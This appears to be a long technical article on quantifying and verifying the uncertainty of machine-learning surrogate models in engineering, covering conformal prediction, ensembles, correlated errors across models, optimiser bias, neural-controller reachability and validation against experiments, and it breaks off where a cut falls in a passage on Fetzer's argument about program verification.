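- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. Each one predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the developers combine the resulting distributions.
- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Its developers choose the initial distributions and update them with data, but only approximately, because the exact calculation is infeasible.
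- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons, repeats the prediction many times and measures the spread.
- A Gaussian process treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on the distance between the inputs. Its uncertainty grows away from the training data.

A 90% interval from any of these methods contains the true value 90% of the time only if the method's assumptions are good enough. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the coverage of Bayesian predictors depends on "many unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions."

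*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 1,000 artificial data points whose true uncertainty was known. The standard deviation rose from 0.1 at either end of the input range to 1.0 in the middle. Split conformal prediction gave a band that was too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. A simple calculation shows that even if the network predicted the mean perfectly, a constant band with 95% average coverage would extend about 1.3 either side of the prediction and cover only about 81% of cases in the middle.

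Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process with constant noise gave similarly uniform bands, and the Bayesian network was only slightly better. The deep ensemble came close to the true uncertainty. A version of conformal prediction that divides each error by a local estimate of its size also came close when decision trees supplied the estimate, but it did worse when a neural network did. This is one artificial problem with a single input, so the ranking may not hold for brackets.

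The two approaches work well together. Suppose an ensemble reports a standard deviation of 4 MPa for one bracket. If its errors were normal, a 90% interval would extend 1.64 standard deviations, or 6.6 MPa, to either side. The engineer can check this factor by dividing each of the 99 calibration errors by the ensemble's standard deviation for the same bracket and sorting the ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.2, the ensemble was overconfident, and the interval should be widened to ±8.8 MPa. The corrected interval still varies from bracket to bracket, but its 90% coverage is guaranteed only on average across brackets.

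Commercial engineering software often reports other measures. *Robustness investigation of cross-validation based quality measures for model assessment* (Most, Gräning and Wolff, 2025) describes those in Ansys optiSLang. The program divides the data into five to ten parts, trains on all but one, predicts the part left out and repeats this for every part. It then calculates the share of the variation that the predictions explain. For a single design, engineers can treat the typical error at nearby points as the standard deviation of a normal distribution, but in one of the paper's examples the distribution of the 100 errors is skewed. The program can also put confidence limits on its quality measures by resampling the errors, but Most and colleagues warn that these limits do not account for badly placed sample points. For example, if the data contain no thin-walled brackets, resampling cannot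 show how accurately the network predicts their behaviour.

### A crash-safety example

*Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model-Orchestrated Workflow* (Ito, Katagiri and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to a surrogate model at the carmaker Honda that predicts 13 measures of leg injury from ten parameters of a car's front end. The team ran 1,800 crash simulations with randomly chosen parameters and held out 20% of them for testing. On the held-out cases, the surrogate explained 87% of the variation on average. The 95% intervals ranged from ±18.4 to ±63.6 newton-metres for bending moments in the leg and were about ±3 mm for the stretch of a knee ligament.

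Ito and colleagues list these widths beside the accuracy figures, but not the share of test cases that fell inside the intervals. Measuring that share on separate test data would give a rough check for calibration mistakes. If 342 of 360 test cases fell inside, the observed coverage would be 95%, and a standard confidence interval for the true coverage would run from about 92 to 97%.

A design is acceptable only if all 13 measures stay below their limits, but each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the misses were independent, at least one interval would miss in 49% of designs. The actual figure could be anywhere from 5 to 65%, depending on how the misses coincide. An engineer who wants 95% coverage for all 13 together could use 99.6% intervals, which require at least 259 calibration cases. Alternatively, the engineer could scale the 13 errors in each case and calibrate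 on only the largest.

The intervals also apply only to the simulations that produced the data. Ito and colleagues replaced the car's detailed structure with springs and masses to make the problem learnable, so even perfect coverage would apply only to this simplified car. They use the surrogate to find promising shapes and leave the final check to detailed simulations. A search program also picks the shapes by their predicted injuries, so they are no longer a random sample from the calibration population.

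### Accepting some predictions and referring the rest

An engineer can use a gate that accepts predictions that look reliable and refers the remaining brackets to the finite-element program. For example, the gate might accept a prediction if five networks agree to within 3 MPa. The engineer needs to know the failure rate among accepted predictions, which can be much higher than the share of all brackets that receive a wrong accepted prediction. If the gate accepts predictions for 10% of the brackets and half of those predictions are wrong, only 5% of all brackets receive a wrong accepted prediction, but an engineer who receives an accepted prediction faces a 50% chance that it is wrong.

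The zero-failure bound applies to the accepted cases if the gate is fixed in advance, so 299 accepted predictions without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Choosing the threshold from the same test data weakens this guarantee. If the engineer tries ten thresholds and keeps the passing one that accepts the most predictions, there are ten chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

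Angelopoulos and Bates explain a general solution introduced in *Learn then Test* (2021). The engineer lists the candidate thresholds and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its failure rate is too high. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error probability by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each test is allowed a 0.5% error probability, so passing requires 528 accepted cases with no failures instead of 299.

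It is often better to order the thresholds beforehand, from strictest to most generous, and test them in that order at the full 5% level, stopping at the first that fails. To approve any bad threshold, the engineer must first approve the earliest bad one in the list. The probability of that is at most 5%, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.

The same approach can control the average of any bounded loss, such as the number of megapascals by which a prediction falls short, capped at 50. This lets engineers limit the size of errors as well as their frequency. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also handles continuous measures, including the total squared error of the predictions used.

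The gate in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept cases and another to set the size of the set of answers it reports. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assigns a value to accepted results and a penalty to each referral, because a gate that refers every bracket makes no mistakes but saves no time.

Calibration data cannot guarantee that a gate will catch brackets unlike any in that data, because it contains none to test the gate on. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a gate that rejects unusual inputs and gives a set of answers for the rest. In their example, the gate wrongly rejects at most 5% of ordinary inputs, and the set contains the right answer for at least 90% of the accepted ones. Both limits apply to inputs from the same population as the calibration data, so neither limits how many unusual brackets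 the gate accepts.

### When several models agree

An engineer without finite-element results may be tempted to ask a second AI model and trust the answer if the two agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this fails. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim at the rate

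p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would share an error on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. In the worst case, the weaker model repeats every error of the better one, and they share an error on 5% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of different models. If the two models' errors had that correlation, they would share an error on 2.1% of false claims, about four times the rate for independent models. The weaker model would then expose 57% of the better model's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

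Several large comparisons have found these correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

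Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, so checking with a second one may still be worthwhile, but they are more likely to share the mistakes they do make. Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade other models' answers. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

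Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same claims, and also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairs from different families shared 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another, the different-family pairs shared slightly more, 8.9% against 8.4%.

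Adding more models does not solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a comparison of 67 models, notes that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how often all the models were wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The rate was almost zero for multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because one of 67 models can easily guess right, but an engineer who asks for a stress gives the models no list of answers to guess from.

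Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the check misses the shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

All these studies used general questions and claims, so their percentages do not apply directly to stress calculations. Engineering models can still share errors, because they can learn from the same faulty data. Five neural networks trained on the same finite-element results for a bracket will all reproduce the error caused by a wrong boundary condition, and their close agreement will make the ensemble's uncertainty look small.

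Engineers can still use agreement between models if they measure how often the agreed predictions are wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers. For the bracket, the engineer can use agreement between two models as the score in a gate, then run the finite-element program on a random sample of the brackets on which they agree. If the sample contains 299 predictions and all are within 10 MPa of the program's results, the failure rate among agreed predictions is at most 1%, at 95% confidence, however strongly the models' errors are correlated.

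## Do guarantees survive inside an optimiser or a larger simulation?

A bound from test data holds for brackets drawn at random, but engineers seldom apply a surrogate model to random brackets. Jakeman and colleagues describe such models as parts of larger procedures, such as design optimisation, control and uncertainty analysis, which call them repeatedly. The procedure chooses the inputs and may feed the outputs into other equations or back into the model.

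### The winner of a search is overrated

Suppose a surrogate model predicts the load capacity of 1,000 bracket designs that all have the same true capacity, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. An optimiser that picks the highest prediction will pick the design with the largest positive error. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the surrogate overestimates the chosen design's capacity by about 3.2% on average, even though its predictions have no overall bias. The average overestimate is 1.5% with 10 designs and 4.9% with a million.

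A conformal interval that covers 90% of random designs would extend 1.64% either side of these predictions. It covers the winner only if none of the 1,000 errors is above +1.64%. Each error has a 5% chance of exceeding that value, so the probability that the interval covers the winner is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The interval still covers about 90% of the 1,000 designs, but it almost never covers the winner, which is the design the engineer will build.

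If the true capacity of the designs also varies, as it does in practice, with a standard deviation of 3%, a high prediction usually reflects a good design. The winner is overrated by about 1.0% but is still about 9.2% better than average, so the search was worthwhile. This overrating is called the optimiser's curse, a name that Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, trace to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. They note that it grows with the number of candidates and the variance of the errors. In their wing benchmark, that variance is largest far from the training data, and optimisation pushes designs into that region.

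A high accuracy score doesn't guarantee that an optimiser using the model will choose a good design. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a surrogate can explain nearly all the variation in performance and still lead to the worst possible choice. For example, it might predict 9,999 of 10,000 designs exactly but rate the worst one as the best. That error hardly changes the accuracy score, but an optimiser that searches all 10,000 designs will always choose the worst one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which splitting the data doesn't help either. The model is accurate overall, but the optimiser moves to a region with little data, where none of the predicted gain is real.

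### What optimisers do to real surrogates

Yang and colleagues tested this on aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. A neural surrogate estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while the trusted flow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. In one experiment, an optimiser made 4,096 surrogate predictions, then sent its 32 best wings to the simulation. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of three loads. The surrogate had returned a score for every wing sent to the simulation, but the simulation returned a valid result for none of them at low load, 26% at nominal load and 37% at high load.

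These failures leave the engineer without a trusted number for most of the chosen wings. They don't prove that the wings would fly badly, because the failures also depend on the meshing procedure, the solver and the time limits. When the optimiser learned from each simulation before proposing more wings, the success rate rose to 77% at nominal and high load, but only to 4% at low load.

*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) optimised the wing of a small glider together with its flight path, using NeuralFoil, a network trained on results from the airfoil program XFoil. For a short landing, an unrestricted optimiser minimised the predicted objective to a value 17% lower than a restricted one did. But its wing section was impossible because the upper surface crossed the lower. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the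 flight path, and where it did converge, NeuralFoil's median error was 13%.

The restricted optimiser had to keep NeuralFoil's own confidence score above 0.6 wherever the glider flew, and the median error fell to 3.5%. After every change to the wing, Affinita and colleagues recompute where to apply this restriction, because the glider flies a different path with each wing.

Some searches do not cause this problem. *ShapeBench* (2026) used NeuralFoil to reduce drag at several flight conditions at once. For the designs from the four best search methods, NeuralFoil's predictions were within 0.50% of XFoil's. Perhaps a shape that has to perform well at several conditions gains little from an error at one of them. Jakeman and colleagues point out that a design model needs to be accurate only along the optimiser's path. However, nobody knows that path in advance.

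### Correcting the interval for the search

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended conformal prediction to designs chosen with the help of the model itself. In the simplest version, the engineer trains the model, calibrates it on separate data, and gives each design x the weight

w(x) = (density of x among the search's proposals) / (density of x in the calibration data).

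Calibration errors from designs that resemble the search's proposals therefore get more weight. The engineer sorts the errors as before and widens the interval until the errors it covers carry 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new design's weight, and because the new design's error is unknown, the engineer treats it as infinite.

Suppose 99 calibration brackets have an average weight of 1, and the search is 20 times as likely as random sampling to propose the new bracket. The new bracket then has 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight. The calibration errors have only the remaining 83%, which is less than the required 90%, so the interval is infinite. This happens whenever the new bracket's weight is above 11.

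The method also depends on conditions that an optimiser can easily violate. The search can change which designs appear, but it must not change how a design's performance depends on its shape. The engineer has to know both densities, and the search must not propose anything that could never have appeared in the calibration data. An optimiser that always returns the same single best design fails the last condition when the design parameters are continuous, because random sampling has zero probability of producing that exact design. The method suits searches that draw designs at random and favour high predictions, as in the protein design that Fannjiang and colleagues study. Even there, the 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new data and a new search.

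*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) covers searches with many rounds, in which each result influences the next proposal. Its general formula needs the joint density of all the data and a sum over every possible ordering of the data points, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings for 100 points. The practical versions again assume that the relation between design and performance stays fixed. *ConfHit* (2026), which offers conformal guarantees for molecules proposed by a generative model, estimates the density ratio from four numbers per molecule, so its guarantees are only as reliable as that estimate.

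### Running the trusted solver again

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by using the surrogate to find a design and then running the trusted solver on it. *CANTO* (2026) did this for car shapes, minimising drag with a network trained on 400 flow simulations and then simulating the optimised shapes with the full original procedure, on meshes of about 22 million cells.

Ma and Zhao make this a general rule that a search may use predictions to choose what to try next, but may base conclusions only on true evaluations. Under this rule, a bad surrogate wastes solver runs but can't cause a false conclusion. A search that treats predictions as measurements can confirm its own mistakes. Ma and Zhao construct an example with two designs in which such a search always certifies the wrong one without running any true evaluations.

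If the engineer runs the solver on several designs and keeps the best, the solver will still tend to overrate the winner slightly. With 32 equally good designs and independent solver errors of 0.1%, it would overrate the winner by about 0.2%. The optimiser can also exploit whatever the solver's equations leave out, such as fatigue.

An engineer who wants to use hundreds of winning designs without checking each one can audit the search instead. In Ma and Zhao's audit, the engineer repeatedly draws a fresh pool of candidates, selects the one the surrogate rates best, and runs the solver on that winner only. If 299 winners pass without a failure, the failure rate among future winners is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing random designs would not show this, because if the surrogate badly overrates 1% of designs, a pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one of them, and it may well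 win.

The audit applies only to one trained model, one pool size and one source of candidates, so retraining the model invalidates it. Ma and Zhao tested such audits on 432 surrogates for tasks with known answers, such as choosing the settings of a machine-learning program. The audit results had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with search performance, while the correlation for R², the usual accuracy score, was as low as 0.33.

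A worst-case guarantee needs no audit, because it also covers the optimiser's choice, provided the search stays in the stated range.

### A surrogate inside a power-grid simulation

*Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation* (Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) examines a surrogate that replaces one component of a simulator, such as a generator, and leaves the rest unchanged. The simulator uses the current predicted by the surrogate to calculate the grid's voltages. Those voltages affect the surrogate and its neighbours, so an error in the current can feed back into the surrogate that produced it.

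Let ε be the largest error in the current, and let E be the error in the simulation's state, such as the generator's angle and speed. Ellinas and colleagues show that E grows at a rate of at most αE + cε. If E starts at zero, then after a time T

E(T) ≤ cε (e^{αT} − 1)/α.

The same formula bounded the error in a neural network's solution of an equation, but here the error in the current replaces the residual. The constant c describes how strongly an error in the current disturbs the voltages and how strongly the voltages then disturb the state. The constant α combines the component's tendency to amplify or damp errors with the feedback through the grid. For c = 0.5 and T = 10 seconds, keeping E below 0.05 requires an error in the current below about 0.05 if α is −0.5, but below 0.0003 if α is +0.5.

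The researchers tested the effect of the grid on a single generator connected by a power line to a very large system. They added the same kind of disturbance to the current in a strong grid and in a weak one, rather than using a neural network. In the weak grid, the line has a higher reactance and the voltage responds more to the current. The largest current errors in an eight-second simulation were almost identical, at 0.01995 and 0.01997 in normalised units. But the largest deviation of the simulation, which adds the errors in state and voltage, was 2.3 times as large in the weak grid (0.01801) as in the strong one (0.00775).

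In separate experiments, Ellinas and colleagues trained neural surrogates for generator models with two, four and six state variables. A deliberate search for bad cases, limited to 100 simulated trajectories per model, found larger errors than random sampling, mostly near the edges of the operating range. The true maximum errors may be larger than those found. For the largest model, the residual rose in short bursts during rapid changes, while the error in the solution accumulated. The current with the largest mismatch depends on the rotor's angle, so a small error in the angle can become a larger one in the current. Ellinas and colleagues consider the surrogates promising for restricted operating ranges, but not yet suitable as unrestricted replacements.

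The ε in the bound compares two complete simulations, one with the surrogate and one without, so an engineer can't simply use the error from a stand-alone test, which compares outputs for identical inputs. Inside the grid, the surrogate's errors change its own next inputs. The researchers also calibrated conformal intervals for the current, but the bound requires a limit that holds throughout a simulation, and a 95% interval for individual values doesn't guarantee that.

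Some surrogates are easier to check in use. Heuermann, Hannebohm and Bachmann, in *Residual-Informed Learning of Solutions to Algebraic Loops* (2025), used a neural network to replace equations that a simulator has to solve simultaneously at each step. A program can put the network's answer into those equations and measure the residual before continuing. On a model of a 14-bus American power grid, this cut simulation time by about 60%, and error control kept accuracy at the usual level.

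### Errors over many steps

A surrogate can also advance a whole simulation, with each output becoming the next input. Suppose one step adds an error of at most δ, and the true system multiplies an existing error by at most L. After n steps the error is at most

δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or nδ if L = 1. With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.1 for L = 0.99, 1 for L = 1, and about 2,100 for L = 1.01. When L is below 1, the system forgets old errors faster than new ones accumulate, and the total stays below δ/(1 − L) however long the simulation runs.

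Here δ must bound the error at the states that the surrogate itself reaches, which may differ from any in its test data. The engineer can instead use a δ that holds along the true path, but L must then describe how much the network amplifies errors. A network verifier can bound that amplification. In both cases δ is a maximum error, so an average test error is not enough.

### Networks that control machines

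A neural network controller's commands affect its next inputs, so engineers have to analyse the network and the machine together over time. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates two steps. A network verifier bounds the commands that the controller can give anywhere in the current set of states. A second program then applies the physical equations to all those states and commands, up to the next command. This produces a tube that encloses every possible path, and the system is safe for the period analysed if the tube contains no unsafe state.

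*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing the exact sets of reachable states is intractable, so tools compute larger ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that each step remains sound because the computed set contains every state the system could reach next. But the overestimate can grow quickly. Suppose a cart is within 1 metre of its target, and every half second its controller sets the velocity to −x, where x is the position. The true distance halves at each step. If the tool tracks only the separate ranges of position and velocity, both initially −1 to 1, it calculates that the cart could be 1.5 metres away after one step and 58 metres away after ten. To avoid this, it has to keep the relation between position and velocity, as linear bounds do inside a network.

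*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four current tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and a small network must keep a safe distance for five seconds. The benchmark supplies the equations for both cars, including air drag, and a proof applies only to cars that obey them. One tool, immrax, analyses controllers that respond continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system.

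Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified controllers on a real, small-scale racing car that steered by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They had verified that the modelled car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the corridor walls for seven seconds. In a real corridor with its reflective surfaces covered, the car drove safely about 90% of the time. It crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered. Reflected beams made solid walls look like gaps, an error the sensor model did not include. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later modelled this noise for use in verification.

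The physical model can itself be a neural network, as in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026). The computed reachable sets then describe the network's approximation of the real system. An engineer can extend the proof to the system itself by adding an unknown disturbance to the model at every step, but only if the disturbance is at least as large as the model's error.

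### When guarantees for parts combine

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a contract that guarantees something about its outputs if its inputs satisfy an assumption. Suppose a thermal surrogate predicts temperatures to within 2 °C everywhere in the bracket, provided the engine produces less than 5 kilowatts of heat. A stress solver predicts the peak stress to within 6 MPa, provided its input temperatures are accurate to within 2 °C. Together, these contracts guarantee the peak stress to within 6 MPa when the engine produces less than 5 kilowatts of heat, without anyone having to analyse the whole system at once.

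This works only if the first guarantee implies the second assumption. For example, the root-mean-square bounds for the three-dimensional heat equation would not establish "within 2 °C everywhere". Probabilities of failure also add up, as they did for the 13 injury measures. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its error limit, every simulation could contain a failure.

Loops need an additional condition. Air loads bend a wing, and the bending changes the loads. Suppose one surrogate predicts the load from the bending and another predicts the bending from the load, each to within 1% when its input is exact. Suppose also that a 1% error in the bending changes the load by 0.5%, and a 1% error in the load changes the bending by 0.8%. If a and b are the percentage errors in load and bending, then

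a ≤ 1 + 0.5b and b ≤ 1 + 0.8a,

which gives a ≤ 2.5 and b ≤ 3. The bound exists because 0.5 × 0.8 is less than 1, which control engineers call the small-gain condition. If the product were 1 or more, the inequalities would allow errors of any size. It would also not be enough to know that the load is within 2.5% whenever the bending is within 3%, and the reverse. Errors of 50% in both would be consistent with those two statements.

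A surrogate's validity range creates a similar circular dependence, because the error is small only within the range, and the simulation stays within the range only if the error is small. Engineers can sometimes resolve this by following the simulation through time. Suppose a generator surrogate is valid for speeds within 2% of nominal, and the true speed stays within 1.5%. If the error bound keeps the simulated speed within 0.4% of the true speed for as long as the surrogate remains valid, the simulated speed can never reach the edge of the range.

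This argument requires a range that a program can check. A generator's speed is a single number, but no simple limits on the 38 wing parameters in WingBench separate valid from invalid designs. Yang and colleagues trained standard classifiers to predict which wings would fail in the flow simulation. They reported AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random failing wing as riskier than a random successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.71 on data like the training data and, depending on the load and the classifier, 0.41 to 0.75 on wings proposed by optimisers. A structural program that receives loads from such a surrogate gets a plausible number for every wing and cannot reliably check the assumption behind it.

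## When does a correct computation describe the real object?

An error bound like those that Haugen and colleagues compute limits how far a network's output can be from the exact solution of an equation. A real bar of metal may not obey that equation exactly, so engineers have to measure the object to learn how far a correct computation is from it.

### The arithmetic of a validation test

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), which engineers call V&V 20, sets out the arithmetic. Let S be the simulated value of a quantity of interest, D the measured value and T the unknown true value. The comparison error is

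E = S − D.

Both values contain errors:

S = T + δ_model + δ_num + δ_input and D = T + δ_D.

Here δ_model is the model-form error, the difference between reality and the exact solution of the model's equations. The numerical error δ_num comes from solving the equations approximately, δ_input from slightly wrong inputs, such as the angle of a wing, and δ_D from the measurement. Subtracting removes the unknown T and leaves

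δ_model = E − (δ_num + δ_input − δ_D).

Engineers don't know the three errors in the brackets, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. A mesh study gives the numerical uncertainty u_num, repeated runs with varied inputs give u_input, and the experimenters supply u_D. If the errors are independent,

u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²,

and the model-form error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. In the example below, each u is a 95% limit.

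Suppose a simulation predicts that a wing has a lift coefficient (lift scaled for the wing's size and speed) of 1.05, and a wind tunnel test measures 1.00. The numerical, input and experimental uncertainties are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. The difference between the two results is E = 0.05, and the combined uncertainty is u_val = √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03, so the model-form error lies between 0.02 and 0.08. The uncertainties are too small to account for the difference, so the model overestimates the lift.

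Now suppose the 1.05 came from a surrogate model that adds an uncertainty of 0.04. The total uncertainty becomes √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the error range widens to between 0 and 0.10, so the engineer can no longer tell the error from zero. The engineer knows less than before, even though the result may look better, because the error could now be as large as 0.10 instead of 0.08. A careless experiment also makes a wrong model harder to tell from a right one, because it increases u_D.

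For this reason, V&V 20 has no pass mark. *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* (Hills, 2010) describes the standard's aim as quantifying accuracy for one specified variable at one specified validation point, under the conditions of the actual experiment. The simple formula fails if the errors are not independent. For example, if the engineer uses one airspeed reading both to set up the simulation and to scale the measured lift, an error in that reading shifts both S and D, and the formula needs an extra term.

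### A neural network for an airfoil

*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) applies this arithmetic to a real surrogate. The researchers simulated flow over the NACA 0012, a symmetric wing section that NASA uses to test turbulence models, at angles from −10 to 10 degrees and Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million. A higher Reynolds number means that viscosity affects the flow less. The simulations solved equations for the average flow and used an empirical model for the effect of turbulence. To estimate the numerical uncertainty, the researchers compared meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million elements.

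The surrogate was a small network that predicted the lift and drag coefficients from the angle and the Reynolds number. Kirsch and colleagues trained it on 90% of the simulated cases and repeated the training 100 times with different splits. They used the gap between the largest and the average prediction at each angle as the surrogate's uncertainty, and added the square of that uncertainty to the sum in the standard's formula.

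In cross-validation, the network's root-mean-square error was about 0.0006 for the lift coefficient and 0.0002 for the drag coefficient. Its relative error against wind-tunnel measurements that NASA published in 1988 was much larger, though below 20% over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift predictions near zero degrees, where the lift is almost zero. The simulations had nearly the same errors against the wind-tunnel measurements. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024), a set of slides, concludes that the network inherited most of its error from the simulations. At a Reynolds number of 4 million, which lay between the simulated values, the network was about as accurate as at the others.

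At most points the error was larger than the validation uncertainty, so Kirsch and colleagues attribute it to the model. Part of it may have come from the inputs, because the study left out the input uncertainty, u_input. For example, the simulations assumed that the oncoming air had a turbulence level of 5%. The team also estimated the experimental uncertainty only roughly, from how closely two wind-tunnel readings at nearly the same angle agreed. Comparing the two can't reveal an error that affects both. The wind-tunnel results also depended on the grit that the experimenters glued to the wing to make the flow turbulent. Wrapping it around the front edge lowered the maximum lift-to-drag ratio by 20 to 30% compared with a strip further back.

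A surrogate inherits errors because its total error is a sum:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulation) + (simulation − reality).

Network verifiers, conformal intervals and larger training sets can only limit or reduce the difference between a surrogate and the program it imitates. Suppose a finite-element program calculates 180 MPa for the bracket, but the real peak stress is 200 MPa because the bolted end is not perfectly rigid. A surrogate that reproduces the program exactly will also be 20 MPa too low. If an engineer has proved only that the surrogate is within 10 MPa of the program, it could be 30 MPa too low. The two errors can also partly cancel. At some angles, the airfoil network was closer to the wind tunnel than the simulation it was trained on, but an engineer cannot assume the same will happen with another wing.

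Engineers can reduce the second difference with measurements. Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for its known bias. This requires measurements taken under conditions close enough to the conditions of use for the correction to apply there.

### From the tests to the conditions of use

Such measurements are often missing. Jakeman and colleagues quote Schwer's observation that people originally developed models to make predictions where nobody could or would obtain experimental data. In their own example, scientists might calibrate a model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier with the present speed of the ice surface and validate it against the last decade's movement of the line where the ice begins to float. They would then predict how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100. Each step has fewer data than the one before and depends on more physical processes.

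Engineers can estimate the model-form error under new conditions by fitting a curve to the validation errors and extending it. For example, if they load the bracket to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 kilonewtons (kN), they can fit a straight line to the differences between calculated and measured stress and extend it to 20 kN. The usual statistical interval for the error is then 2.3 times as wide at 20 kN as at 6 kN. Even the wider interval assumes that the line continues. If the metal starts to yield at 15 kN, the real error will depart from the line, and the five tests give no sign of this. *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi), a follow-up to the airfoil study, fits the validation error in this way and checks the fit on held-back points. Such a check is worth making, but it supports the fit only in the region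 that the points cover.

Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced a more flexible method in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form, it treats each measurement as

y(x) = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where m is the model, θ stands for its uncertain parameters and δ is an unknown function that represents the model-form error. The method describes δ by a Gaussian process, which far from the data returns to whatever the engineer assumed beforehand. If that assumption was an average error of zero with a standard deviation of 5 MPa, the 95% range at 20 kN will be about ±10 MPa, whether or not the metal yields.

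If engineers leave out δ, fitting the model may give the parameters wrong values that compensate for the faulty equations. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrate this in *Learning about Physical Parameters* with a simple machine that loses some output to friction. Suppose an effort of x produces an output of 0.65x/(1 + x/20), and the modeller ignores friction and fits a straight line, θx, to 11 accurate measurements between x = 0.2 and x = 4. The best fit is θ = 0.563, well below the true efficiency of 0.65. The line is only 4% too high at x = 4, but at x = 20 it predicts 11.3 when the true output is 6.5. More measurements between 0.2 and 4 would make the modeller more certain of the wrong value.

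A third approach puts the uncertainty in the part of the model where the physics is doubtful. For the bracket, the balance of forces holds at any load, but the stiffness of the bolted joint is uncertain. Engineers can use tests to find a range of stiffnesses that fits the data, then calculate the stress in the new conditions across that range. The reliable equations carry the uncertainty to the new case, so the engineer only has to judge whether the joint will behave there as it did in the tests. Jakeman and colleagues report progress with such hybrid models, which embed a less reliable part in reliable equations, but consider the problem largely unsolved for purely learned models. A network that predicts stress directly from shape has no separate equilibrium equations for engineers to rely on, or joint model they could test on its own.

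### Can anyone verify a model of a physical system?

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that the problem lies deeper than a lack of data. One of them is the philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program verification* (1988). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deductive proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms and definitions.
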